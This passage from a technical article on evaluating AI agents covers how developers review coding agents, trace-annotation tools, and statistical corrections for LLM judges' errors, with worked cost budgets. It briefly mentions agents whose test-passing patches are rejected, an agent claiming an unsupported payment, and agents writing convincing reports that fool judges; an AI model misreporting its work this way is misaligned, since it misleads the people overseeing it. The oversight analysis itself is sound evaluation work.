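Suppose people find 12 failures, software finds 20, and eight failures are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 20 ÷ 8, or 30. Together, people and software have found 24 different failures, so about six remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones.

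### How developers check their own agents

Developers who use coding agents have to decide how much to read before they accept the code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Most participants never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They divided work into small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, often by spot-checking. One participant looked over the name and inputs of each function before submitting code and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary.

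Many participants relied on test results instead of reading all the code. They recognised that this works only if the tests are good. Relying on tests calls for caution, because METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed a benchmark's tests.

Several participants treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, but an agent can leave more than one plan. In 535 sessions with both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found little overlap between the two (an average F1 score of 0.275). Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plans later, in terms of the code. A developer who approves the task list may therefore know little about the detailed changes that follow.

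Participants also trusted agents more in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to check the agents' work. One had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers matched, although two models can make the same mistake.

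The amount of review depended on what the code was for. One participant read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues needed someone who understood exactly how it worked. Others let agents work almost freely on prototypes. Corrections added to the reviewing, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something else and the developer would have to review the code again.

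Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a prototype that nobody will depend on. For other work, the interviews cannot show whether the shortcuts are safe, because the researchers did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The participants also delegated fairly small tasks, and a longer run would leave more to review at the end.

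Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which most of the visible fixes for misunderstandings between developers and agents required an explicit correction from the user. Users catch some failures, but the ones nobody noticed are also missing from these records.

### What annotation tools let reviewers record

Teams that need comparable labels from several reviewers can use annotation software such as Potato, an open-source program that lets reviewers label traces at several levels of detail. Potato can import traces from LangSmith and Langfuse, which Anthropic lists among the platforms developers use to record traces and run automated evaluations.

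| What the reviewer labels | Labels in Potato's examples | Possible use on the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Success, partial success or failure; efficiency; safety | Mark the run as a partial success |
| One step | Correct, incorrect or unnecessary | Mark the payment as incorrect |
| A passage of text | Unsupported claim or incorrect fact | Mark the claim that the agent paid $31 |
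| Two runs | Which agent did better | Prefer an agent that removed the protection plan |

Labels for individual steps help a developer locate a fault, but they can make it harder to notice when the agent skipped something it should have done.

Potato's *Web Agent Annotation* describes overlays that mark the agent's actions on screenshots. A red circle shows a click, a blue frame surrounds the target, and other marks show scrolling and mouse movements. Reviewers can step through the run, use a strip of thumbnails and turn the overlays off. In the kettle run, the agent never touched the ticked box, so no overlay would draw attention to it.

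A review program's default settings can also affect what reviewers see. Potato limits screenshots to 800 pixels in width by default, so a 16-pixel tick box on a page 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to 10 pixels. It also shows the agent's reasoning by default, but a team can hide the reasoning if it wants reviewers to judge the actions first.

Potato measures agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa for categories and Krippendorff's alpha for rating scales. Teams can also include runs with known answers and require reviewers to pass a training stage. The example in the documentation has five practice items and a pass mark of 80 per cent. A reviewer who is right only 60 per cent of the time would pass this test about a third of the time, so teams need more items to screen reviewers.

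The documentation also includes a sample error checklist with nine types of failure and a "no errors" option, but no "other" option. A reviewer who notices a failure that isn't listed would have to force it into an existing category or leave it out. Teams that want to discover failures they haven't anticipated should add an "other" option and a space to describe what happened.

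## How many human labels an automated judge needs, and what they cost

The number of traces a team needs to read to check an automated judge depends on how often the judge is wrong, how precise the final score has to be, and what a human review costs. Several statistical methods can combine a few human labels with a large number of machine verdicts. Depending on the judge, using one can save most of the cost of human review or increase the total cost.

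### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of successful runs that it passes, or one minus its false fail rate. Its *specificity* is the share of failed runs that it fails, or one minus its false pass rate. The judge's observed pass rate includes the successes it passes correctly and the failures it passes by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

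Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a lenient judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 62 per cent of an agent's runs. The agent's true success rate is (0.62 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.22 ÷ 0.55, which is 40 per cent. In 1,000 runs, the judge passes 380 of the 400 successes and 240 of the 600 failures.

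Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The paper simulates a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For most true pass rates, 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

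The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. The measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by J, so if an agent's true pass rate rises by 10 points, the lenient judge's score rises by only 5.5. The direction of the bias depends on the agent, because this judge overstates true pass rates below about 89 per cent and understates those above it.

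Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ N + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b) ÷ n₀ + t² × a(1 − a) ÷ n₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the observed rate on N judged runs, t is the true rate, a is sensitivity and b is specificity. People have labelled n₀ failures and n₁ successes. With 10,000 judged runs and 200 random human labels, of which about 120 are failures, the lenient judge's corrected score has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

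Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than people alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent, even under the most favourable conditions. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met this requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

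### Estimating the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels more efficiently. People review a random sample of n runs that the judge has also graded, and the average difference between the two shows how far off the judge is. The team adds this difference to the judge's score on N other runs, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

estimate = judge's mean on N runs + mean of (human − judge) on n reviewed runs

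If people pass 80 of 200 reviewed runs and the lenient judge passes 124 of them, the average difference (human minus judge) is −0.22. Adding this to the judge's 62 per cent pass rate on the other 10,000 runs gives a corrected estimate of 40 per cent.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate:

variance = Var(judge) ÷ N + Var(human − judge) ÷ n

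For the lenient judge, Var(judge) is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. It disagrees with people on 26 per cent of runs, so Var(human − judge) is 0.26 − 0.22², or 0.2116. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.2356 ÷ 10,000 + 0.2116 ÷ 200, or about 0.00108. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.24 ÷ n, so matching this precision would take about 222 of them. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts to the 200 human labels therefore improves precision as much as adding about 22 more human labels.

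A judge that scores 0.95 on both measures disagrees with people on only 5 per cent of runs. Var(human − judge) therefore falls to 0.0499, and the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 877 would without the judge.

The basic method gives the judge's verdicts full weight, however poor they are. A tuned version chooses the weight:

estimate = human mean on n runs + w × (judge's mean on N runs − judge's mean on n runs)

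Setting w = 1 gives the basic method, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight w is the covariance of human and judge verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) × Var(judge). In the example, it is 0.55 for the lenient judge and 0.88 for the accurate one. The table shows how many human labels the 200 are equivalent to under each method.

| Method | Lenient judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 200 | 200 |
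| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 87 | 743 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 222 | 877 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 287 | 943 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large, random samples, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the older correction for pass-or-fail labels. They also show that no other method can improve on the tuned version without further assumptions. With the best weight on the judge's labels, a bad judge wastes the money spent on it but does no other harm. A team has to estimate that weight from its own labels, so a small sample may not give the best one.

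A weak judge can save only a limited amount of human labelling, however many verdicts it gives. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction cannot make a set of human labels more useful than twice as many labels without the judge. With unlimited verdicts from a judge that correctly identifies 90 per cent of successes and 90 per cent of failures, each human label is worth at most 2.7 labels without the judge if the agent passes 40 per cent of its tasks, and at most 1.6 if it passes 90 per cent. As agents improve, a judge whose accuracy stays the same saves less human labelling.

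This limit does not always apply to agents, because checking an order confirmation can be much easier than placing the order. It is more restrictive when the judge has to solve the task itself. Judges also do poorly on preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68.34 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If its errors were balanced and each side won half the time, adding its labels to 200 human labels would give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 231 human labels alone.

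### A worked budget

This example uses illustrative prices of $30 for a run that a person reviews and $0.30 for one that only the judge grades. In the experiments on trace displays, people usually took four to nine minutes to judge a finished run. $30 pays for nine minutes of an expert's time at $200 an hour, or half an hour of careful reading at $60 an hour.

Suppose a team wants a standard error of 2 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus four points. If people do all the reviewing, the team needs 0.24 ÷ 0.02², or 600 reviews, which cost $18,000.

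With a judge, the team also has to divide its money between reviews and machine verdicts. An extra dollar spent on judging reduces the variance by Var(judge) ÷ (N² × price of judging). An extra dollar spent on reviews reduces it by Var(human − judge) ÷ (n² × price of a review). The budget is at its best when these two amounts are equal, which gives

N ÷ n = √[(Var(judge) ÷ Var(human − judge)) × (price of a review ÷ price of judging)]

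With the accurate judge, the best ratio is about 22 judged runs for each reviewed one. The team then needs about 152 human reviews and 3,350 machine verdicts, which together cost $5,600. With the lenient judge, the best ratio is about 11, and the team needs 585 reviews and 6,170 verdicts, which together cost $19,400. About $1,850 of that is spent on judging, which saves 15 human reviews worth $450.

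Tuning the weight given to the judge's verdicts reduces the cost to $5,100 with the accurate judge and $14,000 with the lenient one. Even a judge that passes 40 per cent of failed runs can save some money if the team gives its verdicts less weight.

These figures assume that the runs already exist, as they do when a company samples its customers' sessions. Otherwise, producing the runs can cost more than grading them. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 web-search tasks. Collecting the 1,600 runs took 1,037 hours of machine time (about 39 minutes per run), and evaluating them took 318 hours (about 12 minutes per run). The next table adds an illustrative $2 for producing each run.

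| Method | Runs already exist | Each run costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $18,000 | $19,200 |
| Accurate judge and people | $5,600 | $10,100 |
| Accurate judge and people, tuned | $5,100 | $8,500 |
| Lenient judge and people | $19,400 | $27,900 |
| Lenient judge and people, tuned | $14,000 | $17,300 |

With the untuned method, the best ratio for the accurate judge falls from 22 to about 8 because each additional verdict now requires another $2 run. At about $12 a run, the method would save nothing.

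According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a budget is well divided when the expensive labels account for the same share of the uncertainty as of the spending. The accurate judge's $5,600 budget meets this condition, since reviews account for 82 per cent of both. In the paper's own experiment, where the expensive labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, 50 of them on 1,000 prompts caused about 90 per cent of the uncertainty but took less than half the budget, so buying more would have been better. Combining these labels with cheaper ones ranked systems with 94 per cent accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything, but this does not show how much a team would save on human labels.

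A judge also costs money to develop. Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks on the Universal Verifier, which would cost $12,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour and 40 hours a week. That is about what the accurate judge saves in a single evaluation, so the investment makes sense for a team that expects to run several.

### Published prices

The illustrative prices assume that a human review costs 100 times as much as a machine verdict. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) describe work at Salesforce in which three people and a Gemini model rated 209 recordings of conversations with a customer-support voice agent on eight qualities. They estimate that, at the company's usual rate of evaluation, human rating would also cost roughly 100 times as much as machine rating.

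Despite its low price, the model could not replace people on every question. When Sayyad and colleagues distorted the sound in eight recordings by clipping it, the human raters' average score for audio clarity fell for all eight, and the model's fell for none. But the human ratings were also an unreliable standard. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, ranged from only −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight qualities. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this mainly to most scores being near the top of the scale.

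*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) assumes a wider gap, with $5 for a human judgement and $0.01 or less for a machine one, a ratio of at least 500 to 1. But the $5 is for judging a chatbot's answer. Having a person follow an agent through dozens of screenshots will cost more, and so will using a judge that makes many calls to a language model, as the Universal Verifier does.

The best number of judged runs per review is proportional to the square root of the ratio between the price of a review and the price of a verdict. If a review costs 400 times as much as a verdict instead of 100 times, the team should judge twice as many runs per review. A rough estimate of prices is therefore good enough for planning. A rough estimate of the judge's accuracy can be expensive, because the budgets for the accurate and lenient judges differ by almost $14,000 at the same prices.

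### Wrong labels and unrepresentative samples

All these methods treat the human label as correct. If reviewers wrongly pass a tenth of failed runs, they will record a pass rate of 46 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent. A team that reaches its target standard error of 2 points will then report an interval of about 42 to 50 per cent, which excludes the true rate. More runs will narrow the interval but not move it towards 40.

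The reviewed runs also have to represent the runs the team wants to score. Developers often have old labels or a collection of difficult cases, but reusing them can bias the estimate. Suppose the human labels used to correct the lenient judge come from an earlier set in which half the runs succeeded, and the judge's average error on that set was 17.5 points, compared with 22 on the new set. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate a success rate of 62 − 17.5, or 44.5 per cent, instead of 40.

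The older correction would still give 40 per cent, because it depends on the judge's error rates for successes and failures and not on how many of each there are. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Their advice and that of Chen and colleagues suit labels obtained in different ways. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if reviewers can label a random sample of the new runs. The older correction is more suitable if a team has to use labels from a set with a different success rate, but only if the judge's error rates for successes and for failures are the same in both sets.

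### Rare, severe failures

A random sample will usually miss rare failures. If reviewers find none in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

A judge can search many more runs, but its false alarms make the rate of severe failures hard to estimate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a severe failure, and the judge flags nine of these and 1 per cent of the harmless runs. It flags about 109 runs, of which about 100 are harmless. To correct the count, the team needs to know the false alarm rate very precisely. With 200 human labels, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the 0.1 per cent rate of severe failures.

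It would be better for people to review all 109 flagged runs, because the purpose is to find the failures. This would cost $3,270 at the illustrative price, but it would not find the failures the judge missed. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs, at a cost of $90,000, and find no severe failures to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged runs contains one. Planting failures for the judge to find would cost less, but would test only whether it catches failures that someone has thought of.

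### When the agent or the judge changes

A judge can be more lenient with new agents than with old ones, as happened on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose the accurate judge passes 5 per cent of an old agent's failed runs and 20 per cent of a new agent's, because the new agent writes more convincing reports. Both agents succeed 40 per cent of the time. If the team corrects both scores using the old agent's error rates, it will get 40 per cent for the old agent and 50 per cent for the new one, and report a 10-point improvement that did not happen.

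The Universal Verifier's results also suggest that a judge's error rates on one agent do not apply to another. On Fara-7B's runs, the verifier passed about 68 per cent of the successes and almost none of the failures. At those rates, it would pass at most about 68 per cent of GPT-5's runs, even if all of them succeeded. It passed 71 per cent, so correcting for those rates gives GPT-5 an impossible true success rate of 104 per cent. Sampling error could explain a discrepancy of this size, but the verifier could also be better at recognising GPT-5's successes.

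In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much shared error rates can distort estimates. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check every estimate. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
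|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (confidence interval −49 to −19), although Gemma was actually ahead. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true value.

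Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. In maths, the difference was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still falsely put Qwen ahead. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify shared labels, especially when two agents have similar scores.

A new judge needs less human work than a new agent, because the team can test it on runs that people have already labelled and calculate its error rates from those labels. The team has to repeat this test whenever it changes judges, because a newer model may apply a different standard. Sayyad and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked recordings about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash but gave much lower scores on several qualities. A team that switched from Flash to Pro without checking could wrongly conclude that its voice agent had become worse.

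Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, give an example of how much a new judge can change a score. They first had a small model grade its own answers to questions about old conversations, then regraded the answers with GPT-6.1 Terra and had a second model settle selected cases. Of 872 definite new grades, 94 differed from the originals, and 84 of those changed from incorrect to correct. If the other ten went the opposite way, the overall pass rate rose by about 8.5 points although the answers were identical. Two people then graded a random sample without seeing the new grades. After they settled their differences, their grades matched 92.9 per cent of the new ones in the sample (kappa 0.805), which is good evidence that the new grades were usable.

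### Sending uncertain runs to people

Reviewers can save time by focusing on runs where the judge is likely to be wrong, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. This can improve individual labels, but it does not give an unbiased pass rate, because nobody checks the mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

Suppose the accurate judge's verdicts are uncertain for 1,000 of 10,000 runs, and 32 per cent of those verdicts are wrong, compared with 2 per cent for the other 9,000. If people review all 1,000 uncertain runs, they can correct 320 errors, but 180 remain among the confident verdicts. If all 180 are false passes, the reported pass rate will be 1.8 percentage points too high.

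Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, avoid this bias by giving every run some chance of review. They use the following value for each run:

value = judge + (human − judge) ÷ chance of review, if a person reviews the run

value = judge, if nobody reviews it

The average of these values is the estimated pass rate. If a run had a 5 per cent chance of review, the human correction to it is multiplied by 20, because it also represents similar runs that nobody reviewed. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best chance of review is proportional to the square root of the probability that the judge is wrong, capped at 1.

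In the example, an uncertain run is 16 times as likely to be wrong as a confident one, so people should review uncertain runs four times as often. With 500 reviews, they would read about 154 uncertain runs and 346 confident ones, because confident runs are much more common. A plain random sample would need about 740 reviews to estimate the pass rate as precisely.

The savings depend on how well the team can predict the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena and reached their target precision with about 40 per cent of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater in that test was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict its choices. On a set of answers with human labels, their method still reduced the error, but choosing runs by uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random because the judge's uncertainty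 estimates were too inaccurate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a formula for the best share of runs to pick at random for human review when the team has no useful measure of uncertainty. At the prices in the worked budget, that share is about 5 per cent for the accurate judge. For the lenient judge it is 100 per cent, unless the team gives the judge's verdicts less weight.

A team has to record each run's chance of review when it chooses the run. Extra runs that a reviewer picks because they look interesting have no known probability to divide by, so they should not count towards the pass rate, though they can help developers fix the agent. Schemes in which earlier results decide what people review next need their own formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to one such case, in which people compare pairs of models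 and earlier preferences influence which pair comes next.

### Reporting a score from an automated judge

A published score of 62 per cent could be the pass rate given by people, the pass rate given by a judge, or a judge's pass rate after correction. Fiedler recommends saying which it is and naming any correction method. A report should also give the number of human labels and say whether they came from the agent that the score describes. Readers need the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, to see how much the correction depends on them.

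The confidence interval for the pass rate has to include the uncertainty in both the human labels and the judged runs. For the lenient judge's 10,000 verdicts, an interval based on the verdicts alone would be about 61 to 63 per cent, although the true rate is 40 per cent. The tuned method with 200 human labels gives a much wider interval, about 34 to 46 per cent, which contains the true rate.

Small samples of human labels often produce wide intervals. When Lee and colleagues used a tenth of their human labels to correct the scores of six chatbots, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide. They contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time but were too wide to distinguish models that differed by a few points.

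Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time can still misstate a pass rate by up to 10 points in either direction, depending on how its errors divide between false passes and false fails. Without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99 per cent for every model before raw scores could reliably rank models that differ by one or two points. They also found that a judge based on Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate on a set of exam questions, got the order of the ten best models badly wrong.

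### When a judge can work alone

Full automation is sometimes the most accurate choice for a given budget. At a true pass rate of 40 per cent, the accurate judge overstates the rate by one point. With 10,000 verdicts, its typical error is about 1.1 points and the cost is $3,000, while 600 human reviews would have a typical error of 2 points and cost $18,000.

But the team needs human labels to know that the judge is this accurate, and the bias changes as the agent improves. The same judge understates a true pass rate of 90 per cent by four points. The team can reasonably check the judge against human labels once, then collect new labels when the agent changes substantially. In between, it can use the judge alone for routine comparisons of similar versions, because a developer checking whether yesterday's change broke something needs an answer quickly and can tolerate a small, steady bias.

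Automation is also the only realistic choice at a very large scale. Human review of the 9.2 million traces that Claude read for Anthropic would have cost $276 million at $30 per trace. A human label on each result also adds little when a tested programmatic check covers everything that matters, such as whether a calculation gives the right number.

Adding more automated judges is not a good substitute for human labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes by a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 48.2 per cent with five, because the votes tended to repeat the same mistakes. Stronger judges were less biased, but one still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

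For a published score, the best share of runs for humans to review falls slowly as the judge improves. By the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, at the prices used here, the best share is about 5 per cent if the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and still about 1.5 per cent if the judge is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time.
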